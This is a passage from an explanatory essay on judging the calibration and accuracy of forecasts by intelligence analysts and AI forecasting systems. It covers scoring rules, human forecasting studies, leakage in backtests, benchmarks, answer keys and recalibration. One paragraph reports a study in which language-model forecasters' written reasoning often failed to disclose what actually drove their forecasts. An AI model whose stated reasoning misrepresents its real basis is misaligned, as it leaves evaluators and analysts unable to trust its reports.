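Papers on machine learning often report a figure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the judgements into bins by stated probability, take the gap between the average probability and the share true in each bin, and average the gaps, counting each bin by its size. For the analyst, with one bin for each of her three probabilities, this is

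(20 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 60 × 3.3) / 100 = 8 percentage points.

If all claims at 50% or below are put into a single bin, that bin holds 80 claims with an average stated probability of 20%. Of those, 16 were true, which is also 20%. The bin shows no gap because the 50% claims came true less often than stated and the 10% claims more often. Regrouping the same judgements this way lowers the expected calibration error to 4 points.

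Too few bins can therefore hide errors, as *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) points out. It reports that earlier work used 15. But using more bins leaves fewer judgements in each, so chance has more effect. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the sample. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a cube-root rule, under which an evaluator needs eight times as many judgements to justify twice as many bins. A vendor's expected calibration error can't be properly assessed without knowing the bins and the number of judgements in each.

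The measure also ignores discrimination. Inspector A, who wrote 25% beside every container at the port, has an expected calibration error of zero.

For intelligence and police work, there's a worse problem. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims. It gives 99% to 20 of them, of which only ten are true, and it is perfectly calibrated on the other 980. Its expected calibration error is

20/1,000 × 49 points ≈ 1 point.

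The vendor could honestly advertise an average error of 1%, even though half of the 20 claims at the top are false and those are the claims most likely to lead officers to raid a home. Whatever the average is, an evaluator should look at the top rows of the calibration table separately, with their counts.

### Questions that stand or fall together

All these calculations assume that the judgements fail independently. But the analyst's 20 claims at 90% might concern only four militias, with five claims about each.

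A standard correction gives the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judgements, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 20 judgements in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about seven. The range for her true rate widens from 48–85% to about 34–91%. It now includes 90%, so we can no longer conclude from these judgements that she is overconfident, although she may well be.

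Evaluators usually have to guess the correlation, but one with enough groups can instead draw whole groups at random from the log many times and measure how much the score varies. Either way, 500 questions about six crises provide much less evidence than 500 independent questions would.

### The Canadian record

Before judging a system's scores, an evaluator will want to know how well people do at similar work. Few agencies have tracked this. One that did was a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa.

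Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that these analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a number, on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, which appeared in the internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the division later decided what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

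The Brier score was 0.074, which splits as follows:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts' discrimination was very good. It accounted for 76% of the base-rate uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts scored 94% on the measure used for the port inspectors, where a perfect ranking scores 100%. Senior analysts scored 95% and junior analysts 91%.

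The calibration error of 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points. That is slightly worse than the invented analyst's, but the Canadians erred in the opposite direction. They were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are habitually cautious because they have to defend their assessments to managers and sceptical readers.

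Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct on paper. Mandel and Barnes raised the odds of every forecast to the power 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 90% into about 99%. This cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. A simpler version moved each forecast to another step on the division's own scale and cut the gap to 4.6 points.

They chose the power of 2.2 to fit the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. The simpler version also turns every 90% into 100%, and a single failure among those would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the adjustment. It would, for example, worsen the invented analyst's Brier score from 0.170 to 0.188, because she is overconfident.

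The 1,514 forecasts came from a set of 3,881 judgements. A quarter of those were explanations, not predictions, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). Of the 2,315 plain forecasts left, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert to a number, and 381 had outcomes that the experts could not clearly determine. To test how much these exclusions mattered, Mandel and Barnes gave the unclear outcomes partial scores, which raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treated the vague forecasts as 50%, which raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still far better than the 0.240 that would have come from always forecasting the base rate.

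A more serious objection is that the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers observe that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires a forecast to be both correct and nearly certain, and that 96% of them covered periods of less than a year. The best teams in an American forecasting tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods. The experts rated the difficulty of the Canadian questions only afterwards, when hindsight can make questions look easier than they were.

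Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used 3,622 forecasts to test the objection that easy questions explained the results. If that were so, the near-certain forecasts should have been best at separating true from false, but they were worse at it than the others. The reports' key judgements also scored as well as the rest. These findings weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because the whole set could still be easier than the questions another agency faces.

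In the follow-up, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44%) were worded too imprecisely to score. The good scores also reflect what the analysts meant, which may not be what their readers understood. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of about ten years of this Canadian work, reports that accuracy fell substantially when readers had to rely on their own interpretation of the probability words.

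### American reports against a prediction market

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) measured what probabilities readers inferred from 41 well-regarded American intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They turned passages in the reports into 99 questions about future events. Five experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probabilities they implied, though most questions had only two or three readers. Of 83 questions with at least two readers, 22 had answers that differed by 50 percentage points or more.

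Meanwhile, staff across the American agencies bet on the same questions in a prediction market on a classified network. They staked points instead of money, and the price of a bet served as the group's probability.

Stastny and Lehner's main result is that the market had a lower average absolute error (0.302) than the reports (0.416). But absolute error is an improper scoring rule and can mislead badly. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0% to every question would have given an average error of about 0.18, lower than both. Stastny and Lehner say the Brier score led to the same conclusion, and their calibration table allows a rough check of that claim.

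| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| About 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| About 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| About 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| About 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

If every forecast is placed at the middle of its band, the reports have a Brier score of about 0.22 and the market about 0.14. Always answering 0% now scores 0.18, which no longer beats the market. Always answering 18%, the base rate, would have scored 0.15. This is a severe benchmark, because nobody could have known the base rate in advance, but the market beats it only narrowly, and most of the market's discrimination comes from the six questions in the bottom row.

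Both sources overestimated how often events would occur. Of the 24 events that the reports gave a probability of around 70%, eight occurred. Stastny and Lehner have no firm explanation, but they suspect the questions were unusually hard.

Market prices also reflected newer information, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. Newer information can explain only part of the market's lead, because the lead was smallest for the oldest reports, and when the readers adjusted their figures for recent events, the reports' average error fell only from 0.416 to 0.394.

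It is less clear that the reports themselves were at fault. Before opening a report, each reader had written down a personal forecast on the same question, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argues that this forecast influenced how the reader interpreted the report. The personal forecasts and the probabilities readers inferred from the reports had a correlation of 0.52. Some correlation is unavoidable, since both concern the same events and everyone gives a far-fetched event a low probability. Mandel's comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence. The personal forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188, while the probabilities inferred from the reports scored 0.252. These averages count a question once for each reader, so they differ from the rough check above. If five people working alone could match the market, its advantage over the reports may owe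 little to the wisdom of crowds.

The readers' Brier scores also varied widely, from 0.145 to 0.362, so five different readers might have produced a different result. Market participants chose which questions to bet on, whereas analysts usually write about the topics they are given. The significance tests in both papers treat their data points as independent, but the 99 questions came from 41 reports, and questions from the same report are not independent.

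A report can also be useful in ways that its implied probabilities don't capture. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the forecast became more accurate. These readers had apparently learned from the report's evidence and analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

### Officials' first impressions

Both studies cover finished strategic analysis about the future, and neither tests detectives or judgements about existing facts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) does include such judgements. In surveys at four defence colleges, nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners gave the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most of the statements were about the present, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the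 world combined.

The officials were heavily overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. They had some idea which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

The errors were also larger at the high end. Statements rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, compared with a gap of 33 points for those rated 90%. Some evaluators combine the two ends of a calibration table, treating 10% for a claim as 90% against it, which would have hidden this difference. To check whether the wording of the questions was responsible, the study gave half the officials a statement and the other half its opposite. For example, one half judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians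 than ISIS, and the other half judged the reverse. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%. Over 280 questions they came to 110%, so the officials leaned towards believing whichever version they saw.

The two groups were doing different work, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Canadian one. The Canadians wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had managers who reviewed the drafts. The officials were filling in a survey on a range of subjects, with less effort than they would give to a real decision. An AI system that scores better than the officials has beaten people's first impressions, which are much easier to beat than a reviewed assessment.

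## Testing an AI system on events it cannot already know

Before scoring an AI system's answers, an evaluator has to make sure that the system did not already have access to the correct ones. An analyst who writes a forecast on 1 March cannot look at April's newspapers, but a language model tested in 2026 on the events of 2024 may have been trained on reports of them, or may find those reports with a search engine. Either would be leakage, in which information about the answer reaches a system that should be tested blind.

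### Live questions or past ones

The safest test uses live questions, which the system answers before anyone knows the outcome. The evaluator would have to wait two months to score a forecast of the ground attack on the consulate's town. Building a long record takes much longer. The Canadian division needed almost seven years to collect its 1,514 scorable forecasts, and an AI model is obsolete well before that.

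Developers often run a backtest, in which they give the system only information that existed on some past date, ask it about events that have happened since, and score hundreds of answers at once. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that rerun the same past questions with different instructions to see which instructions would have produced better forecasts. Human forecasters can't be retested this way because they remember what happened.

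Backtests are very prone to leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) traces it to training data, search results and the choice of questions.

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model, after which it should have no information about events, but they offer this date as guidance and don't guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It reported no meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided that the developer doesn't later add facts to the model's standing instructions.

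Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but website owners update pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. The order of the results can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 brings up American politics, because the ranking reflects what people have since looked for when they search that date. Removing pages that contain later information doesn't correct the ranking. It is more reliable to search an archive saved at the time, using simple word-matching or an old ranking model.

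The least obvious way for answers to leak is through the choice of questions. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 backtest includes that question, the answer has to be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a yes before then. One benchmark of questions settled by January 2024 asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and only a yes could have been settled that early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions, and at least 10% of another's, had answers that could be deduced this way. They recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the backtest.

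Some developers write their questions after the events, from news reports. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October. On one set of questions written this way, even simple programs got more than 80% right by exploiting patterns in how the questions were written.

Small leads in a backtest deserve suspicion, although Paleka and colleagues have no proof that leakage inflated any published score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median of expert forecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Even that low rate could affect many questions, because a system may read many results for each one. If it read 20, and the leaks were scattered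 at random, about 28% of the questions would have at least one leaked result. Leakage on that scale could easily explain a lead of 0.003.

### Search, comparisons and numbers

An evaluator also has to decide whether the system may search. Without search, the test measures what the model can do from memory and reasoning, and leakage is easier to control. Allowing search makes the test closer to what people will use, but the system may find other people's forecasts. If the question comes from a prediction market, the system can repeat the market price and appear to forecast as well as the crowd. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much each one improves on it.

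Whether a score is good depends on which forecasts it is compared with. A system that beats the base rate may still be worse than a freely available prediction market price. A comparison with experts is fair only if they answer the same questions as the system, at the same time and with the same documents. An agency considering a system for its own analysts should include those analysts' forecasts in the test.

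Most tests also need more questions than people expect. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored one model on 1,502 questions and got a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval of about ±0.01. With similar questions, the interval would be about ±0.022 for a test of 300 and ±0.05 for a test of 64. A comparison of two forecasters is more precise when both are scored on the same questions, because an unexpected outcome usually worsens both scores.

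These intervals assume that the questions are independent, but a single large event can decide many of them at once. Suppose a test has 100 questions that will all come out true if one candidate wins an election and false if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. A system that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whoever wins. An overconfident system that answers 90% to every question has an equal chance of scoring 0.01 or 0.81. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, but it still gets the better score half the time. Buyers who choose the system with the best score in one test period may therefore be choosing the overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date.

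The vendor should not choose the test questions, because even well-meant choices change the result. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested on 1,614 questions settled after the cutoffs of all its models, but left out sports, weather and cryptocurrency as hard to model. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on subjects like these. An agency could avoid this kind of selection by drawing questions at random from those its customers asked last year and moving the deadlines forward.

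### What language models score without search

Two recent tests gave language models only the question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Nel asked five models 300 of these questions, all about events settled in October and November 2025. The answer was yes to 40% of them, so forecasting 40% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.240. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227. The others scored between 0.339 and 0.433, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

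Nel attributes these results to overconfidence, but a scoring fault may partly explain them. The instructions asked each model for a yes or no and then for the probability that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was apparently stating confidence in its own answer, so a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance of yes. The other three low scorers show the same mismatch to a smaller degree. Claude mostly followed the instructions, with 191 noes and 177 probabilities below 50%.

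If GPT-5.2's figures are instead read as confidence in its own answers, it was about 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. A rough recalculation from Nel's tables then gives a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of 0.433. That is much better, but the model would still be overconfident and no more accurate than a forecast of the base rate. Evaluators who collect both an answer and a probability should check that the two agree before scoring them.

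Claude's overconfidence is hard to attribute to chance. It gave about 95% to 20 events, of which 14 happened. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 2,000 tries. But Claude's lead of 0.013 over the base rate could well be luck on a test of 300 questions.

Li and colleagues used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On the half that settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Of two older, smaller Qwen models, one scored about the same as the base rate and the other scored worse. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones. With about 1,500 questions, the Claude models' advantage over the base rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

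Neither test fully rules out leakage. Two of Nel's models have cutoffs in October 2025, the month the questions began to settle, so there is no safety margin. Li and colleagues treat everything from 30 June 2025 as unknown to the models, but they list later cutoffs for three of the Claude models, one as late as January 2026. The only Claude model with an earlier cutoff, Opus 4.1, had the best score, so the scores show no sign that the others gained from leaked answers. Neither study scored a crowd or a group of experts on the same questions.

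### What forecasting systems score on live questions

ForecastBench continuously tests systems on questions about events that have not yet happened. It accepts new entries at any time because half-yearly or yearly comparisons would miss much of the progress. Some questions come from prediction markets. Others are generated from databases using templates, such as whether a price or a count will rise by a certain date. Entrants may use search and combine several models. Scores are adjusted for question difficulty and run from 0 to 100, with 50 corresponding to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

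Harford's newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gives the standings in about September 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 68.9. The best specialised AI system scored 68.8, the general public 62.8, and ordinary language models a little over 61.

In July, ForecastBench's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which describes several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. This is a weaker claim than saying they are equal. The p-value is 0.41 for the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would fall at least as far behind them as Google's did about one time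 in seven. That doesn't show that Google's system is worse, but it does little to show that it is equally good.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute bridges the gap with a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which it admits grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favour whoever has the most data, and that with enough entries one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports it. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, at least one would do so 88% of the time. (The true figure would be lower, since the systems answer overlapping questions.)

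A system can match the superforecasters without beating the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had demonstrably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

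The other main evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to the Hindustan Times article, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The order was not very stable, as a 20 August leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) has AI systems first, fourth and fifth.

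Metaculus (2026) also runs FutureEval, which compares AI systems with a team of its professional forecasters. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, the professionals usually won clearly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

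| Test | Beat the base rate? | Beat the crowd? | Beat experts? | Leakage excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench (Nel) | One model of five, narrowly | No comparison | No comparison | Not fully |
| Polymarket questions (Li and colleagues) | Four models of six | No comparison | No comparison | Not for three models |
| ForecastBench, best systems | Not reported | Beat the general public, but not demonstrably the market price | About level with forecasts from 2024 | Yes, though entrants see market prices |
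| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Not reported | Winner beat every other entrant; no comparison with their combined forecast | Winner beat every human entrant | Yes |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | About level with ten professionals | Yes |

### Why the results differ

The first two tests measured a language model answering from memory, while the leading live entries are larger systems built around these models. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant or stale, and combines forecasts from several models. On ForecastBench, the specialised systems score about seven points higher than ordinary language models, which score slightly below the general public. An agency that buys access to a chatbot will probably not get a specialised system's score.

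The models also differ in age. Nel and Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, while the Cup took place in summer 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so part of the gap may soon close.

Leaderboards draw attention to the best of many entries, whereas Nel and Li and colleagues report every model they tried. The choice of entries makes a large difference in FutureEval, where the ten best bots were 0.26 points per question behind the professionals but a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind.

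### From public questions to secret ones

None of these tests used secret evidence, and few of their questions resemble an intelligence agency's. KalshiBench has 83 questions on sport and six on world affairs. Li and colleagues have 34 on geopolitics in the later period, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored an excellent 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 a poor 0.229, but 34 questions are too few for either score to mean much. About half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted came from ACLED's conflict data. These seem more relevant, but they differ from the minister's question about what one militia commander intends to do, because they are about whether recorded violence in some region will rise, and there is a long public record of that.

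The leading systems are good at finding and combining public information quickly. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to secret questions, where there may be three reports, one of them false, and no market price to start from. Governments are interested nonetheless. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government.

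Intelligence customers also ask conditional questions, such as what the militia would do if the government closed the border. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

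An evaluator should test separately for the effect of planted evidence by running each case with and without the suspect document and recording how far the probability moves. Reading the system's written reasoning is not enough. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) either removed an article that a small forecasting model had relied on or inserted a fabricated one. When removing an article changed the forecast substantially, the model's written reasoning failed to reflect the change in 23% of cases. For fabricated articles, the reasoning failed to disclose their influence only 2.9% of the time, but a system can cite a forged report and still treat it as true.

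Some outcomes never become known. Suppose a system makes 50 claims about a rival army's weapons and gives each a 90% probability of being true. The agency eventually learns the truth about 30 of them, and 27 were correct, which looks like perfect calibration. But the true rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 54%, if the other 20 were all false, to 94%, if they were all correct. As with void questions, the missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample.

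If a system scores poorly on public questions, there is good reason to doubt it on secret ones. Even a good score justifies only a trial, in which the system could work on the agency's own network for several months with the same documents as the analysts. The analysts would record their probabilities before seeing the system's, and both would go into the judgement log.

### Closed cases and their answer keys

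For questions about existing facts, an evaluator can use closed cases. The evaluator gives the system the file as it stood on, say, the fifth day of an investigation, and compares its answer with the facts established later. Famous cases are unsuitable because their outcomes appear many times in training data. If the question is whether Iraq had stockpiles of chemical weapons in 2002, for example, changing the names is unlikely to hide such a well-known story. Unpublished files are much better, because a model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

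Even an unpublished case file can reveal the outcome. Detectives who settle on a suspect collect his phone records, interview his friends and photograph his car. If the evaluator removes only the charge sheet, the system can identify the suspect by how much of the file is about him. The evaluator has to rebuild the file from dated records and check folder names and later notes for clues to the outcome.

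The evaluator then needs an answer key. A conviction is a poor one, even though courts record it clearly, partly because the evidence that convinced the jury is often the same evidence that is in the file. If a witness picked out the wrong man, the error may mislead the detectives, the jury and the system, and the evaluator will mark the system's mistake as correct.

Suppose 100 burglary cases ended in conviction, and in ten of them the court convicted the wrong person. One system names the real burglar every time. Another repeats the detectives' original theory, which the court accepted in all 100 cases. The first system scores 90% and the second 100% when the convictions are used as the answer key. If the first system gave each answer a probability of 99%, its correct answers in the ten wrongful convictions would also look like confident errors.

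Acquittals are even less reliable as an answer key. A jury that thinks the defendant is probably guilty, but has a reasonable doubt, must acquit. An evaluator who records that as "did not do it" will penalise a system that gave an 80% probability of guilt, even if 80% was a sensible reading of the evidence. Cases with thin evidence often never reach court, so a test based on verdicts leaves out many of the cases where a confident error is most likely. When a defendant admits a lesser charge in a plea bargain, the plea doesn't establish whether they committed the offence the system assessed.

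A better answer key relies on evidence that neither the system nor the original investigators used. A laboratory might match DNA from the scene without knowing whom the police suspected, or officers might find the stolen goods in someone's garage. For intelligence questions, inspectors might enter the site, or a government might fall and its archives open. This evidence can also be wrong, but its errors are less likely to coincide with the system's.

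Confirmed cases can still be unrepresentative. If customs officers open only the containers that a system flags, they will find its false alarms but almost none of its misses. They should also open a random sample of those it did not flag. Detectives can similarly draw old cases at random, then look for independent confirmation and report how many they could not confirm.

Even a few errors in the answer key can distort the results, especially for the most confident claims. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool settles forecasting questions. If 3% of the answers were wrong at random, claims to which a perfectly calibrated system gave a 99% probability would appear to come true only 96% of the time. An evaluator should recheck by hand the answer for every very confident claim that appears to have failed, and for a sample of those that appear to have succeeded.

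### Constructed cases

In a constructed case, the evaluator invents both the facts and the file, so the evaluator knows the answer for certain. Suppose cash disappears from a police store that three clerks have keys to. In one version of the file, the door log places one clerk there that night, at an hour when nobody had any reason to visit. In a second version, the log is missing and nothing else distinguishes the clerks, so the system should give each a probability of about one-third. If it gives one of them 90%, its confidence has no basis in the file.

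A third version adds an anonymous letter accusing that clerk. In the evaluator's story, the real thief wrote it. The system can't know that, but it can use the rest of the file to judge how much weight the letter deserves. If the file makes clear that the thief would try to frame a colleague and that nobody else saw anything, the letter should slightly lower the probability that the accused clerk is guilty, since a thief is unlikely to accuse himself. If the probability jumps to 85% instead, the system is taking the accusation at face value. Repeating the test with the clerks' names swapped would show whether the names affect the answer.

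Invented cases give the evaluator a kind of control that real files rarely offer, but they tend to be too tidy. Writers include details for a reason, and a system can learn to treat whatever stands out as a clue. Burying the story in thousands of irrelevant documents helps. The evaluator also decides how many suspects are guilty, so the base rate is artificial, and a system that is well calibrated on invented cases may not be on real ones. Invented cases are most useful for finding specific faults, such as trusting a forged letter. An agency can then look for those faults in closed cases and live work.

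## Correcting the probabilities and combining several judgements

If a test shows that a system's 95% claims come true only 85% of the time, the agency can recalibrate the probabilities and still use the system. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a better one, following a rule learned from past outcomes. It needs only a judgement log with the outcomes filled in, so it works even on a vendor's system that nobody outside the company can inspect.

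### Two ways to recalibrate

The usual rule works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and 5% has −2.94. If logit(p) stands for the log-odds of the stated probability p, the corrected probability p′ is given by

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

The evaluator chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. With a = 0 and b = 0.6, a stated 95% has corrected log-odds of 0.6 × 2.94 = 1.77, or odds of 5.9 to 1, which is about 85%. A stated 99% becomes 94%, 70% becomes 62%, and 50% stays the same. Setting b below 1 corrects overconfidence, while underconfident forecasts need a b above 1, such as the 2.2 in Mandel and Barnes's adjustment of the Canadian forecasts. A nonzero a shifts every probability in the same direction, which helps when a source overestimates how often things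 happen.

For the analyst with 100 judgements, the best fit is a = −0.48 and b = 0.62. It turns her 90%, 50% and 10% into 71%, 38% and 14%.

Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with the share of claims given that probability that came true, without fitting a formula. If a higher stated probability has a lower share, the method merges the two groups. The analyst's 90%, 50% and 10% become 70%, 40% and 13%. Isotonic regression can follow a lopsided pattern, such as overconfidence only above 80%, but it needs more data than methods that fit a formula.

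The analyst's 100 judgements are compatible with any b from about 0.35 to 0.90. Leaving a aside, the corrected value of a stated 95% could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 93%. With 1,000 judgements of the same kind, the range would be 83% to 89%. A few hundred settled judgements are a sensible minimum for the log-odds rule. Isotonic regression estimates each step separately, and 100 judgements are enough to estimate a share of 70% only to within about nine points either way. At 100 judgements per step, ten steps would take at least 1,000.

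Both methods treat each claim separately. If a system gives three rival suspects 80%, 15% and 5%, the rule with b = 0.6 produces figures that add up to 110%, so someone has to rescale them to total 100%.

### Whether the gain will last

Replacing the analyst's three probabilities with the observed shares lowers her Brier score from 0.170 to 0.159, but only on the judgements used to calculate those shares. Luck probably accounts for about 0.006 of her calibration error of 0.0107, which leaves about 0.005 of real miscalibration. If she adopts the observed shares, she removes that miscalibration, but the luck becomes an error in her new probabilities and adds about 0.006 to her Brier score on future judgements. On this rough estimate, the full correction gains her nothing. Lowering only her 90% claims would probably still help, because the gap between 90% and the observed share was too large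 to put down to chance.

An evaluator should fit a correction rule to older judgements and score it on later ones. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tried a log-odds rule on a forecasting system that searches the web and keeps running notes on the evidence. He found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model. His test was also lenient, because the data used to fit the rule could include other forecasts on the same question as the one being scored.

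Even a lasting correction does not change discrimination. A rule that uses only the stated probability cannot separate two claims that were both given 90%, even if one rests on a photograph and the other on a rumour.

### A correction that reads the question

Dai and colleagues tried to get round this limit with a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that takes both the question and another model's forecast as input. It produces a curve showing how plausible each probability is, rather than a single probability. The curve's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is.

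The basic curve is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). With parameters 30 and 20, the mean is 60% and the typical spread is 7 percentage points. With 3 and 2, the mean is still 60% but the spread is 20 points. A model cannot learn from outcomes which width is right, because each event either happens or doesn't, and both curves predict that equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator on human forecasts, and it learned to draw a wider curve where people disagreed.

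They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on later ones from the same two forecasting platforms. They then tried it on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which it had not seen in training. These are the results for forecasts by the model Qwen3-32B, with discrimination on the scale where guessing scores 50%:

| Method | Brier score, familiar platforms | Discrimination, familiar platforms | Expected calibration error, familiar platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | Expected calibration error, Kalshi |
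|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.158 | 66.1% | 11.1 points | 0.238 | 9.7 points |
| Average of ten answers | 0.143 | 70.0% | 9.7 points | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two-parameter rule | 0.142 | 66.1% | 7.9 points | 0.251 | 14.8 points |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 66.2% | 4.0 points | 0.244 | 14.1 points |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 68.6% | 4.6 points | 0.228 | 5.9 points |

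(Their two-parameter rule uses the stated probability itself where the formula above uses its log-odds.)

On familiar platforms, the simple methods achieve most of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the forecaster, the two-parameter rule and isotonic regression each lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and the new calibrator lowered it to 0.125. The human crowd scored 0.061, but on one platform its forecast seems to include prices from shortly before the market closed, when the answer may have been nearly known.

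On Kalshi, both simple corrections made the forecasts worse than leaving them alone. A change in the base rate could cause this. Suppose the analyst moves to a desk where 10% of claims are true instead of 30%, but still writes 90% when she sees evidence of the same strength. Those claims will now come true about 38% of the time, so a correction that lowers them to 70% will still leave them far too high.

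### Other ways to get a probability from a language model

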